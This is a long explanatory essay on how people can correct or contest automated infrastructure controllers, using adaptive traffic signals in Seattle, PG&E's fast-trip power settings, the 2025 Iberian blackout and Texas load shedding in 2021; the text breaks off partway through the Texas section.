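# Contesting and correcting automated systems that run infrastructure

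## What does it mean to correct or contest an automated system that runs infrastructure?

An automated infrastructure management system is software that measures the state of a shared service, such as electricity, water, transport, heating or a data network, and changes how the service runs without a person approving each step. Adaptive traffic signals are a familiar example, and the Canadian city of Kelowna announced the benefits of its own in *We just saved residents 20,000 hours* (April 2026). The controller is the part of the system that turns measurements into actions. The operator is the trained person or organisation with authority over the controller. Affected persons are those who bear the system's effects, usually with no access to the controller. Correcting the system means removing an error in what it does, while contesting it means challenging what it does as an affected person,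 with a real chance that the challenge changes the result.

Suppose a city installs an adaptive controller at a junction where a main road passes an old people's home. Car queues shrink, but the home's residents stand at the kerb for longer.

### The control loop

Adaptive traffic signals work in a loop. The US Department of Transportation's *Adaptive Signals* explains that the system gathers real-time traffic data, algorithms assess performance, and the signals change in response. The City of Alexandria tells residents that cameras detect the size of queues and a central "brain" uses that information to time the lights.

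At the junction by the home, the measurement might be a count of the cars queuing on each approach. For pedestrians there may be only a push button, which registers that somebody wants to cross and nothing about how many people are waiting or how fast they walk. The objective is the quantity that the controller keeps as low (or as high) as it can. A simple one is a cost,

J = D(cars) + w × D(pedestrians),

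where D is the total delay of each group and w is the weight on pedestrian delay. If the city leaves pedestrians out, w is zero, and any change that saves drivers a second lowers the cost, whatever happens at the kerb. The action follows from that. The controller lengthens the main-road green from, say, 50 to 90 seconds, and the full cycle of the lights grows from 80 to 120.

Settings are the limits that people fix in advance. The US Federal Highway Administration's archived *Traffic Signal Timing Manual* lists the main ones: minimum and maximum green, the walk interval, when people may step off the kerb, and the pedestrian clearance time, when they finish crossing. A controller can do considerable harm while staying within these limits. If the walk signal comes once in a cycle of C seconds and lasts W seconds, a person who arrives at a random moment waits (C − W)²/(2C) seconds on average.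 With a ten-second walk signal, lengthening the cycle from 80 to 120 seconds raises the average wait from about 31 seconds to about 50, and the longest from 70 to 110. When w is zero, J does not include any of this waiting time.

Something similar happened on Mercer Street in Seattle in spring 2017, when the Seattle Department of Transportation (SDOT) switched on an adaptive signal system called SCOOT. People soon asked why the walk signal no longer came up by itself. SDOT's *Adapting to Mercer Street* (2017) answered that SCOOT's purpose is to improve traffic flow, and that a walk signal in every cycle, whether or not anyone was there, would be inefficient. MyNorthwest's *Mercer Mess traffic improvement creates issues for pedestrians* reported that most lights gave people 15 to 25 seconds to cross, down from close to a minute. The controller was performing well on the objective the city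 had given it, and nothing had malfunctioned.

Adaptive control does not have to turn out this way, and fixed timing can also strand elderly or disabled people in the road, as Aly and ElAarag (2026) point out in *No Pedestrian Left Behind*. They propose a system that detects such people and extends the signal. In a trial at Manly, in Sydney, thermal cameras detect pedestrians and the signal timing adjusts to them. The NSW Government's *Wait less, walk safer* reports a 34 per cent fall in people stepping out on the flashing red man. The figure is early and comes from the government that ran the trial, but it suggests that much depends on what the controller measures.

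### Overriding, correcting, contesting

Suppose an engineer in the city's traffic control centre sees a crowd of residents at the kerb and forces the lights onto a fixed timing plan. This is an override, a human action that stops, replaces or limits what the controller does while it runs. Only the operator's trained staff may do it, because a mistake at a live junction can cause a crash or jam the next three junctions. The engineer must know what the lights are doing, how the neighbouring signals depend on them, and which simpler mode the junction can safely fall back on. She doesn't need to know why the city chose the controller's objective. Her override doesn't change that objective, so the long waits come back when she returns the junction to the controller.

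Correction is the broader term, covering any human change that removes an error, whether in one action, the settings or the objective. An override may therefore correct a single action without fixing the cause. On Mercer Street, signal staff changed the settings two months after the launch, adding between 8 and 33 seconds of walk signal at six intersections, according to SDOT's *More Time to Walk along Mercer* (2017). By July 2020, most signals in the busiest walking districts showed a walk signal automatically whenever cars got a green light (SDOT, 2020). Signal staff can make changes like these if they know the crossing distances, walking speeds, and how much the extra seconds delay traffic on the other approaches.

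Changing the objective is a bigger step. In January 2021, three senior officials addressed a policy to SDOT's director that was meant to support mobility and access "while minimizing delay to pedestrians" (Emery, Chang and Rasmussen, 2021, *SDOT Policy for Traffic Signal Cycle Time, and Pedestrian Signal Timing*). In the formula above, that amounts to giving w a value greater than zero. Seattle Bike Blog (2020) had reported that the draft lowered the walking speed engineers assume from 3.5 to 3 feet per second. The change gives people 28 seconds instead of 24 to cross 84 feet. SDOT expected it to delay buses and freight slightly.

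Correcting a traffic system's objective takes time from some people and gives it to others, which is a reason to leave the choice to the city's leadership and not to the engineer on shift. The leadership needs to know who is waiting, for how long, and who would wait longer after a change. A correction may just lead a different group to complain. In the Bavarian town of Essenbach, signals stay green longer for large groups, children and people with limited mobility, and heise online covered them under the title *AI traffic lights in Essenbach annoy drivers*. A new policy also doesn't automatically change how every project is evaluated. SDOT's *University District Transportation Technology & Safety Improvements*, which describes a later pilot, reports vehicle travel times (up to 11 per cent better) and their reliability as the results for six adaptive signals, although another part of the same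 project used AI to detect people walking and cycling.

A resident of the home can contest the waiting time by saying that it is too long, asking why, and asking for a change, though she cannot override the controller or rewrite its objective. Anyone affected may contest it without training, but they need to know that a controller sets the timing, who operates it, what its objective is, how long people actually wait, and where to complain. The operator has most of this information, if anyone does. Ostrow (2018), in *Eleven Ways Adaptive Signals Frustrate, Discourage, and Endanger People Who Walk*, built a case against the Mercer Street signals from what a person can see on the pavement, such as walk phases that never came after people had pressed the button, and "don't walk" signals while parallel traffic had a green. He added that SDOT did not measure pedestrian delay, so the most useful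 evidence for a complaint did not exist. His article is advocacy and gives examples rather than counts, but SDOT's own explanation of the missing walk signal supports part of it.

### Four modes of human oversight

What an engineer can do about the junction depends on where the system's designers placed her in relation to the decision loop. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) distinguishes four modes of oversight for AI in critical infrastructure.

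| Mode | What the human does | Infrastructure task |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated (human out of the loop) | Takes no part in routine operation; safety limits and fallbacks are built in | Balancing load on a smart grid within milliseconds |
| Human on the loop | Supervises, and can interrupt or take over | Predictive maintenance and steady-state running |
| Human in the loop | Must approve before the system acts | Restoring or reconfiguring a service |
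| Human in command | Sets goals, limits and the thresholds for escalation | Crisis management and disaster recovery |

Sharma and Pursiainen consider the distinction between the second and third modes crucial. With a supervisor on the loop, the system carries on unless she steps in, whereas with a human in the loop, it waits for her. They treat the four modes as ideal types that one installation can combine or switch between. They derive the modes from earlier literature and technical standards, and the paper reports no trial of the scheme.

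The junction could use several of these modes at once. The engineer is on the loop when she watches the controller adjust the green light from second to second and can override it. She would be in the loop if the city required her approval before a special timing plan went live for a parade. The officials who decide how much pedestrian delay should count are in command. All of these people work on the operator's side, and none of the four modes includes the resident.

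### What makes a system contestable

Research on contestable AI starts from the perspective of the people a system affects. *Contestable Camera Cars* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2023) defines contestable AI systems as "open and responsive to human intervention" throughout their lifecycle, in a way that establishes "a procedural relationship between decision subjects and human controllers". The human controllers are the people who operate the system, not the machine that controls the junction. The definition covers the whole lifecycle because people make important choices long before a system goes live, such as what it will measure. Establishing a procedural relationship is more demanding than being responsive to intervention. An engineer with an override button makes the junction responsive, but that creates no relationship with the people at the kerb.

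That second half owes much to the legal scholar Claudio Sarra, whose *Put Dialectics into the Machine* (2020) starts from the European Union's data protection regulation. In certain cases, the regulation gives people subject to an automated decision the right to human intervention, to express their view and to contest the decision. If contesting meant only that a human looks again, the right to contest would add nothing to the right to human intervention. Sarra therefore argues that a human in the loop can be "of little help" to the person affected unless the two sides engage in "a full dialectical exchange". If a qualified reviewer rechecks the system and confirms its output without communicating with the person affected, that counts as intervention but not as a contest. To contest a decision, the person must be able to put a case and bring evidence, and must get a decision from someone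 equally distant from both sides.

Sarra also has a practical reason to distrust the lone reviewer. Where a machine usually outperforms people, anyone who departs from its output must explain to the organisation why it was wrong this time, so confirming the output is easier. The worry seems reasonable when applied to the junction. Nothing prompts an engineer to intervene when her screen shows falling queues, and she will learn that people from the home cannot cross in the time allowed only if somebody from the home can tell her. However, Sarra's argument interprets a legal text and concerns people about whom a system has made a decision.

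### A harm without a decision

Infrastructure does not fit that last condition. The standard cases in this literature are mortgages, hiring and welfare benefits, which are the examples *The Right to Contestation* lists. In *Conceptualising Contestability*, Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) analysed 65 submissions to an Australian consultation on AI ethics and found disagreement about what contestability is, but agreement that it protects individuals. The submissions also described the steps involved: there has to be a decision, the person has to learn of it and how to challenge it, she has to have an explanation and a clear route to a review, and somebody has to carry out the review.

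Parking enforcement in Amsterdam has nearly all of this. As Alfrink and colleagues describe it, a car with cameras reads number plates, and a human reviewer checks four photographs before the city issues a fine. The motorist can then see the photographs on a website and has six weeks to appeal, and a third-party service will file the objection for free. The resident at the junction lives with similar technology but gets no letter, photograph or appeal deadline. The controller has changed the junction's timing for everyone who uses it. Similarly, when a controller sheds load by disconnecting a feeder, the line that supplies a group of streets, every household on it loses power together.

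The usual explanations don't help the resident either. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) examines explanations such as "the bank would have approved the loan if your income were $5,000 higher". No change to the resident's finances or record would have brought the walk signal sooner. The useful counterfactual is that everyone at the kerb would have waited less if the system had given some weight to pedestrian delay. Huang and Grote also treat contesting as a way to get a past decision revoked or reviewed. Nobody can revoke a 110-second wait, so the resident can only ask for different settings or a different objective from now on.

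Huang and Grote would treat the resident's complaint as a question of "justification", their term for whether a model is fit for use on a whole population. They reserve "contestability" for individual decisions, because the two questions require different information. The burden of proof also differs, since a person contesting a decision has to find the error, while developers and authorities have to justify a model by showing that it is reliable. Placing the burden on them would help the resident, who has only a stopwatch. But the narrow definition of contestability leaves her nothing to contest. The broader definition used by Alfrink and colleagues works better for infrastructure because it covers a system's design and settings, although its term "decision subjects" has to be stretched to include people about whom no decision was made.

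People harmed by the same system can challenge it together. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) recommends class actions, community-led challenges and joint advocacy, arguing that harms such as discrimination are collective by nature and hard to fight alone. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025) divides the ways of explaining and contesting public-sector AI into individual and collective ones, and counts deliberation among stakeholders as a collective form of democratic control. Some of the submissions that Lyons and colleagues read would let other bodies bring a challenge on an affected person's behalf, and one would let people challenge a system that may affect them only in the future.

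The FHWA timing manual already lists a citizen's complaint as one reason an agency might adjust a single intersection. Seattle's pedestrians got further. The Urbanist, a local advocacy site, reports that SDOT's director, the city traffic engineer and other officials met them on site and said they were willing to extend crossing times, stop the signals from skipping the walk phase and include pedestrian delay in future evaluations. It is hard to say whether the meeting led to the policy of January 2021, which came more than three and a half years after the launch. The people affected and the people in charge did exchange arguments, which is most of what Sarra asks for. But there was no neutral decision-maker, because SDOT ran the signals, heard the complaint and decided what to do about it.

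## How does a safe outcome differ from an accountable procedure?

Whether a system does harm is a separate question from whether somebody must answer for it. For example, longer walk signals can solve the crossing problem on Mercer Street without giving pedestrians anyone neutral to complain to.

### Two definitions

Outcome safety is how rarely and how mildly a system causes harm. An analyst can measure it by listing the kinds of harmful event, counting how often each happens in a year (f) and judging how bad a single event is (s):

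H = f₁s₁ + f₂s₂ + …

A lower H means a safer system. H depends only on results, so a careful operator and a lucky one can get the same score. As with the junction's cost formula, any harm the analyst leaves out counts as zero. H also adds everybody's harm together, so it can be the same whether a hundred people lose power once or one person loses it a hundred times.

Procedural accountability is the duty of an identifiable party to give notice and reasons, hear objections and provide a remedy. The political scientist Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a regulator, a court or a council. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. An explanation without a forum is just publicity, and the actor can ignore a judgment that cannot lead to consequences.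 Bovens's definition does not require the forum to include the people affected.

A safe outcome and an accountable procedure can each exist without the other. Two of the cases in the table below come from Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), an investor-owned utility in northern and central California, and the other two use the imagined junction outside the old people's home.

| | An operator must answer to a forum | No forum has examined the system |
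|---|---|---|
| **Little harm** | The junction, after the city shortens the waits, publishes them and has to answer complaints before the council | PG&E's fast-trip settings in summer 2021, judged by wildfire ignitions |
| **Serious harm** | PG&E's planned power shutoff of October 2019 | The junction as first installed, with waits of up to 110 seconds that nobody measures or explains |

In October 2019, PG&E deliberately switched off power to keep its lines from starting fires. A press release from the CPUC, the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the company, put the effect at more than 700,000 customers and an estimated 2 million people. Accountability followed. PG&E had to report on its notices, and the Los Angeles Times' *PG&E failed to notify 23,000 of blackouts* (2019) quoted the report: of 30,026 affected customers enrolled in a programme for people with medical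 needs, PG&E verified that 29,144 had received notice beforehand. The regulator named seven areas for immediate corrective action and opened a probe. None of this gave anybody their electricity back. (The "serious harm" here is the blackout. Counting the fires that the shutoff may have prevented could move the case up a row.)

A breach of procedure can matter even when nobody can show that it hurt anyone. CPUC's *Resolution SED-12* (2024) concerns five planned shutoffs in 2021, in which PG&E failed to send 146,110 required notifications. The commission found no evidence that these failures caused physical or economic harm, but it still treated them as violations, noting that such failures could cause harm.

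### PG&E's fast-trip settings

A power line that touches a branch can start a fire within moments. In 2021 PG&E made the protective devices on many of its lines more sensitive. According to CPUC's *Enhanced Powerline Safety Settings* (2022), when an object strikes a line, the equipment detects the change in current and shuts off the power within a tenth of a second. No person approves the action. Staff decide in advance when the settings apply, using a fire danger scale from R1 (low) to R5 (extreme). The settings go on when the forecast is R3 or higher and off at R1 or R2 (PG&E, 2021). Before heavy rain in October 2021, the company returned 166 of its 170 fast-trip circuits to normal settings, and a week later it switched 40 of them back to the more sensitive ones.

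On 28 July 2021, PG&E began using the settings on 11,500 miles of line, about 45 per cent of its overhead distribution lines in areas of high fire threat. It reported that by 17 October, ignitions had fallen by 80 per cent on circuits with the settings and by 46 per cent across all its high-threat areas, compared with the three-year average. The company's own figures cover less than twelve weeks and compare one season with earlier ones, so weather or tree-cutting may account for part of the fall.

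Later figures support the claim that fires became rarer. PG&E's *Annual Implementation Report for 2025 Wildfire Mitigation Plan* (2026) lists 57 reportable ignitions in high-threat districts in 2025, the fewest since full records began in 2015 and about 58 per cent below the average for 2019 to 2021. That implies a drop of roughly 79 ignitions a year. PG&E credits the recent decline mainly to fast-trip settings and planned shutoffs together, so the whole drop cannot be credited to the settings alone. The percentages also depend on how ignitions are counted. For 2024, PG&E (2025) gives a 65 per cent reduction on lines with the settings when fire danger was elevated, while a notice on Crossings TV gives more than 72 per cent for primary distribution lines.

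Fewer ignitions don't always mean fewer serious fires. Although f in the formula had fallen well below its old level, PG&E counted four ignitions that burned ten acres or more in its high-threat districts in 2023, eleven in 2024 and one in 2025.

PG&E's Fast Trip program also caused outages. CPUC (2021), a letter of 25 October from the commission's president, Marybel Batjer, to PG&E's chief executive, reports more than 500 of them, affecting over 560,000 customers. By the end of December the totals were nearly 600 outages and more than 650,000 customers, according to Pioneer Community Energy and others' *Consideration of Fast Trip Program Rules in the De-Energization Rulemaking* (2022), a motion that four community power agencies and an association of rural counties filed with the regulator. These figures presumably count people who lost power repeatedly more than once.

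The length of the outages is less clear. The motion cites the State Auditor for an average of 17.5 hours, but PG&E wrote that most lasted less than eight hours. Both can be true if a few were very long, and one outage in El Dorado County ran from 17 to 29 August. PG&E then refined the settings circuit by circuit and reported that the average size and duration of outages had returned to their earlier levels. In 2025 the average interruption on these circuits was 137 minutes per customer.

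Every outage came without warning because the devices react in a tenth of a second, but PG&E could have told customers in July that it was about to make their lines more sensitive. It conceded that it had launched the programme "without adequately communicating about the potential impacts". It also had no analysis of how the settings would affect reliability, because it had never used them against wildfire before. The customers who lost power included 13,914 in the programme for people with medical needs. Only 14 per cent of those had taken part in PG&E's backup-power programmes by the end of September.

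Pioneer Community Energy and others collected complaints from across the region. An elementary school in El Dorado County lost eight days of teaching. A 71-year-old widow in the Santa Cruz Mountains carried water home in buckets because her well pump had stopped. A squirrel chewing on a line cut off power to more than 5,300 customers for a day. In Butte County, a customer started a fire while trying to run a generator during an outage. These examples were chosen to support a motion, so they provide little evidence of how common such harm was, but a count of ignitions on power lines would leave all of them out.

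The motion also estimates the economic damage in 2021 at over $170 million. It cites the State Auditor's rates, which put the cost of an outage at $0.07 a minute for a household and $21 a minute for a small or medium business. At those rates, a ten-hour outage costs a household $42 and a business $12,600. One business therefore counts as much as 300 homes, and a home where somebody depends on a breathing machine counts the same as any other.

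### What the regulator required

Batjer wrote to PG&E with eleven questions to be answered within two weeks. She also ordered the company to track its fast-trip costs separately and to report every month on the customers affected by each outage, its duration, its cause if known, and the efforts to restore power within 60 minutes. PG&E continues to file these reports. In its *EPSS Monthly Outages Report* (2026), dated 17 August, the company says it still cannot count the customers who depend on electric well pumps, except those who documented a well to receive a generator rebate. It also explains that its 60-minute target was for responding to an outage, not for restoring power.

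In 2022 PG&E more than doubled the programme to 25,500 miles of line. That July, the local bodies filed a motion asking for binding rules modelled on those for planned shutoffs, which cover advance notice, help for vulnerable customers and prompt restoration. They argued that it makes no difference to a household without power whether a person or a device opened the circuit. They did not oppose the settings in principle, and pointed out that they represented some of the communities hardest hit by fires that utilities had caused. They relied on a test the commission already applied to power shutoffs, which covers both outcomes and conduct. The danger avoided must outweigh the harm done, and the utility must take all reasonable steps to lessen the impact and follow the commission's rules.

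Seven months later, CPUC's *Assigned Commissioner's Ruling Addressing July 12, 2022 Motion* (2023) agreed in part. The commissioner accepted that the effects on health and safety were undeniable and ordered a public workshop outside the proceeding, but she set no rules. In November 2024, Energy Safety (2024), the state office that reviews utilities' wildfire plans, was still asking PG&E for progress on evaluating how the settings affect safety.

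CPUC's *Decision Adopting Unified Investor-Owned Utility Customer Reliability Report* (2026) requires the three large utilities to report fast-trip outages as a separate category starting in 2027. They must also explain how they communicate with customers before, during and after an outage. RCRC, the association of rural counties, welcomed the decision in *CPUC Adopts New Reliability Reporting Requirements for Large Investor-Owned Utilities* (2026), but noted that the commission had declined to make utilities identify corrective actions for circuits with chronic outages.

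### Why procedure matters when results are good

One argument is that accountable procedure reveals errors that good results hide. If PG&E had looked only at ignitions, the 80 per cent fall would have seemed an almost complete success. Yet its revised settings cut off fewer customers per fault while still tripping fast, so some of that summer's disruption had added little protection. The regulator was not solely responsible for the change, since PG&E had started recalibrating before Batjer wrote, but with her first question she put on record that the company had not analysed the effect on reliability. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, on contesting government AI systems, similarly argues that individual challenges can uncover systemic errors and save money in the long run.

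Procedure also determines who bears the remaining harm. Nearly 600 outages on 170 circuits is an average of about 3.5 each, but customers on one circuit, Camp Evers 2105, lost power 19 times in four months. Preventing a fire benefits everyone who would have been in its path, while the outages affect only customers on the circuits that lose power. PG&E could leave such a circuit as it is, clear more trees, install animal guards, hand out batteries or bury the cable. H may help rank these options by total harm, but it can't determine how much the people of Camp Evers should put up with for their neighbours, and they have a strong claim to be heard before somebody decides.

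The remaining argument is about respect. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) separates the question of whether a system performs well from the question of what gives someone the right to set its objectives. Abiri summarises the psychologist Tom Tyler's research as showing that people accept even adverse decisions more readily when authorities give intelligible explanations that signal neutrality, respect and a chance to be heard. That finding is about acceptance, and Abiri's examples are mostly online platforms and government agencies, so it may not fully apply to a household that has just lost power. It can also be misused, since a utility that explains bad settings politely may get fewer complaints and keep the settings.

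The moral version of the argument is that PG&E owed its customers an explanation, whether or not it would have calmed them, because it had changed the terms on which they could rely on their power. Batjer seems to take a similar view in her letter. She acknowledged the reported fall in ignitions but described care for how the loss of power affects customers as "overwhelmingly absent".

### Delay, cost and capture

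The most serious objection is delay. PG&E launched the settings in the middle of a fire season, citing the Dixie and Caldor fires among others, and months of hearings beforehand might have led to the loss of homes or lives. This is a good reason to let an operator act first, but a weaker reason for not telling customers, because the utility can send a postcard while engineers are adjusting the devices, and a hearing can follow once the season ends. The slow procedure held up the customers but not the utility, which more than doubled its programme within a year. The local bodies asked for rules in July 2022, and the first annual reports under the new decision are due in August 2027.

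Procedure costs money as well. PG&E held 14 webinars in 2021 and sent emails or postcards to everyone who might be affected, and each monthly report takes staff time. Batjer told PG&E to track spending on customer communication, but without a published total, nobody can compare it with the estimated $170 million in damage from the outages. Holding an inquiry into every outage caused by a squirrel would be wasteful. It makes more sense to match the effort to the stakes, by logging a single short outage in a spreadsheet and properly reviewing a circuit that keeps failing.

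A procedure also risks capture by organised groups, which may bend it to their own ends. Seven organisations or coalitions filed opening comments on the new reporting template, among them local governments, consumer advocates and a disability access group. A household on Camp Evers had to hope that one of them would speak for it. A well-connected town might even get the settings relaxed on its own lines and leave its neighbours with the fire risk. Nothing in the record suggests that this happened here. The best-organised parties were the utilities, which drafted the template and did not list fast-trip outages separately. The commission added that category after local governments and their power agencies asked for it, so the procedure here reduced the utilities' influence over what gets counted.

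### A duty to report and a right to complain

PG&E became accountable by Bovens's definition in October 2021, because it had a duty to answer to a forum, the CPUC, and faced possible enforcement. But it owed that duty to the regulator, not to the people affected. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an agency duty, which officials owe to their superiors, from an affected-person right, which belongs to the person herself and which she can use to make a claim. Its main example is a North Carolina state framework that directs agencies to notify people whom AI may affect but says that it creates no enforceable right. If an agency fails to send the notice, its superiors can object, but the person who should have received it can't use the framework to make a claim.

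Gaikwad and colleagues interviewed nine members of the state's AI Leadership Council and read 49 governance documents from 19 states. They examined what the rules provide but did not measure whether people with rights fare better than people without them. Their framework concerns AI that governments run, but its four questions also apply to a utility's automatic settings.

| Question | Fast-trip settings |
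|---|---|
| Who is affected? | PG&E reports the customers affected each month, with gaps such as well users |
| What harm is tracked? | Ignitions, and the number, length and causes of outages |
| Where can a person complain? | The CPUC's 2022 fact sheet lists public comment pages and contact forms |
| Who has authority to correct it? | PG&E chooses the settings, Energy Safety reviews its wildfire plan, and the CPUC can regulate the company |

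The first two rows describe what Gaikwad and colleagues call procedural visibility, and California has built up a lot of it. It has much less of what the last two rows describe. Anyone may send a comment, but the fact sheet contains no commitment to decide on the settings for a particular circuit. Even organised groups find it hard to make a utility answer. In the proceeding on planned shutoffs, the Center for Accessible Technology sought an order requiring Southern California Edison, another large utility, to justify its conduct. The commission refused, and CPUC's *Decision Denying Petition for Modification of Decision 24-12-005* (2025), a proposed decision, would reject the group's request to revisit that refusal. Gaikwad and colleagues warn of "legitimacy before protection", in which inventories and published plans earn public trust before people have any binding way to challenge a system.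 They present this as a risk to test and have not shown that it occurs.

American law has a model of a right that a person can invoke. Lawfare explains that the Constitution's Due Process Clause requires understandable notice and an opportunity to object across a wide range of government decisions. A disputed bill from a city-owned utility would suit this model well. The utility knows whom it is about to disconnect and can warn her weeks ahead. She can then show that the meter reading is wrong, and a clerk with authority to cancel the bill can do so before she loses power.

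A fast trip offers none of those openings. Customers have no time to object, and because the device cuts off a whole section of line, a customer cannot win her case separately. The constitutional requirement that Lawfare describes applies to government decisions, and PG&E is a company. The EU's AI Act has a similar gap, since it exempts critical infrastructure from its right to an explanation.

A right could apply to the settings instead of the individual trip. Customers on a circuit with repeated outages might be entitled to reasons, a review by somebody outside the utility and a decision on whether to change the settings or provide backup power. This right would be much weaker than the power to pause a system, which some proposals would give residents. The number of reviews would also be manageable. The utilities suggested five interruptions as the threshold for reporting customers with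 repeated outages, and only 46 of PG&E's circuits reached five fast-trip outages in 2021, so there would have been 46 reviews instead of nearly 600.

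## When can a challenge take effect if the system acts in seconds?

PG&E's fast-trip devices act before any customer can object, but a customer has a year to object to a setting that a utility reviews annually. One power grid contains processes at both speeds and many in between.

Most of the figures below come from *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), an inquiry by FERC and NERC, two American bodies that oversee grid reliability. Several concern frequency, the number of cycles alternating current completes each second. Frequency is normally 60 hertz (Hz) in North America and drops when customers draw more power than generators produce.

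| Process | Time scale | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Protective device on a fast-trip line | A tenth of a second | CPUC |
| Automatic load shedding when frequency falls too low | About half a second | FERC and NERC |
| First stage of frequency control, in which generators adjust their own output | Seconds | FERC and NERC |
| Relays that disconnect Texan generators at low frequency | From no delay to at least nine minutes, depending on how low | FERC and NERC |
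| Traffic signal cycle | 80 to 120 seconds | The imagined junction outside the old people's home |
| Emergency reserves from customers who have agreed to use less | 10 or 30 minutes | FERC and NERC |
| Survey of load-shedding relays before the summer peak | A year | FERC and NERC |

### The condition for live correction

A person can correct a system while it runs only if the correction takes hold before the harm occurs:

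t(notice) + t(decide) + t(act) + t(fallback) < t(harm)

Both sides are times measured from when the error begins. The last term on the left is the time the fallback state, a simpler mode prepared in advance, needs to take effect.

The time available to intervene can vary widely, as two examples with invented numbers show. In one, the voltage on a transmission line starts to climb, and within a minute generators will begin disconnecting to avoid damage. An engineer can bring the voltage down by switching on extra equipment. In the other, a failed sensor makes the heating controller in an old people's home run at full power. The rooms start at 22°C and warm by 1.5°C an hour. If 30°C is dangerous for frail residents, the staff have 8 ÷ 1.5 hours, or 320 minutes, to intervene.

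| Step (illustrative) | Voltage rise | Overheated building |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 30 seconds | 60 minutes |
| Decide | 60 seconds | 15 minutes |
| Act | 60 seconds | 10 minutes |
| Fallback takes hold | 5 seconds | 45 minutes |
| **Total** | **155 seconds** | **130 minutes** |
| **Time until harm** | **60 seconds** | **320 minutes** |

The engineer would fail even if she decided instantly, because the other steps take 95 seconds. The staff at the home have more than three hours to spare, and a resident can start the correction by complaining about the heat. But a slow process gives people time to intervene only if someone or something is monitoring it. If the fault begins at eleven at night and nobody checks until seven, noticing it alone takes 480 minutes, and the condition fails. An alarm at 25°C would go off after two hours and bring the total to 190 minutes.

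### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

On 28 April 2025 the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed within about a minute and a half, and more than 50 million people lost power. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the briefing on an inquiry organised by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, calls it the first European blackout caused by excessive voltage.

Voltage depends on reactive power, which moves back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. Many Spanish solar and wind plants absorbed it in fixed proportion to the electricity they generated, so whenever their output fell, they absorbed less and the voltage rose. Protective devices disconnect a generator when the voltage exceeds a certain level. The grid then loses that generator's absorption, so the voltage rises further and the next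 generator is more likely to disconnect.

Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* gives a timeline of the blackout in Spain and Portugal. Voltages began to rise at many points from 12:32:00. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada tripped, disconnecting 355 megawatts (MW) of generation. Substations near Badajoz lost 727 MW at 12:33:16, and another 928 MW disconnected across several regions over the next two seconds. By 12:33:19 the Spanish and Portuguese grids were falling out of step with the rest of Europe's, and the last link to France disconnected five seconds later. Operators therefore had 57 seconds from the start of the voltage rise to the first large loss of generation, and only 22 more before the two grids began to separate from the rest of Europe's.

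Shunt reactors, which are coils that absorb reactive power, could have helped, but at 12:32 only about 58 per cent of their capacity in Spain was connected. Staff switched them by hand and could not connect the rest in time. The problem was also hard to foresee because, according to pv magazine, the operators had no real-time view of the gap between the reactive power the system needed and what generators were supplying.

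Manual action had worked earlier that day. In the half hour before the collapse, power on the grid swung back and forth on two occasions, first for five minutes and then for three. Operators in Spain and France damped the swings by cutting exports and reconnecting lines. Both measures raised the voltage, though it stayed within the permitted range. Operators had also disconnected some of the reactors during the swings, when voltage was low. Together, these actions left less room to handle the collapse, which happened in seconds.

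Automatic load shedding activated as designed in both countries, but it did not save the grid either. It was meant mainly for shortages of generation, which lower the frequency, and it could not stop a cascade of disconnections that high voltage had triggered.

The panel mostly recommends changes to make before the next event. It wants grid operators to automate the shunt reactors, generators to respond to voltage directly, and Spain to keep its main network between 380 and 420 kilovolts instead of allowing up to 435. It also asks operators to check generators' protection settings, because some plants disconnected at voltages they were supposed to withstand. According to Enlit World, ENTSO-E also calls for suitable alarm settings. In the condition above, alarms shorten the time to notice, automatic reactors remove the human steps, and a lower voltage limit lengthens the time until harm.

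### Contesting the settings beforehand

Settings leave much more time for a challenge. In Texas, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which manages most of the state's grid, orders load shedding by specifying how many megawatts to cut. Local transmission and distribution utilities then decide which circuits to disconnect. Under the rules in force in February 2021, as FERC and NERC describe them, at least 25 per cent of load had to be on circuits with automatic relays, which disconnect load in steps as frequency falls. The utilities were supposed to keep these circuits out of manual load shedding as far as possible. They also protected circuits with critical loads, such as hospitals, police stations, waterworks and customers with life-sustaining equipment at home.

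People can contest such rules in two ways. A customer can apply for critical status, which means accepting the criteria and claiming to meet them. Someone can also challenge the criteria by asking the regulator to add a category or to limit how long any one circuit stays off. Local bodies in California did this when they asked for binding rules on fast-trip outages. To challenge the criteria, people need to know what they are, including how a utility chooses among unprotected circuits. Texans who later sued alleged that there was no rational plan for this choice and that the utilities had proceeded "ad hoc". The Texas Supreme Court's opinion, FindLaw's *In re Oncor Electric Delivery Co. LLC*, summarises these allegations without deciding whether they are true.

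One serious error was in an application form. Gas-fired power stations depend on wells and processing plants that themselves need electricity, but most of the gas facilities that FERC and NERC surveyed did not have critical status. A facility had to apply to its utility for that status, and the state's form excluded "field services", which could have deterred gas producers from applying. In February 2021 the utilities cut power to some of these facilities, which reduced the gas supply to power stations and worsened the shortage that the cuts were meant to relieve. FERC and NERC could not determine how much of the lost gas was due to load shedding, because ice was bringing down power lines at the same time. The Texas Railroad Commission, which regulates oil and gas, revised the form in March 2021. Anyone who read the form before the storm could have asked for the same change without knowing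 how a relay works.

### Four minutes and four days in Texas

Just after midnight on 15 February 2021, generators in Texas were failing in the cold faster than ERCOT, the grid operator, could compensate. At 1:20 a.m. ERCOT told utilities to shed 1,000 MW of load, and the grid's frequency briefly recovered. Then five more generators failed or dropped to zero output within five minutes. At 1:51 the frequency fell below 59.4 Hz, the level at which relays on many generators start a nine-minute timer. If the timer had run out, about 17,000 MW of generation would have disconnected, and the whole ERCOT grid might have lost power.

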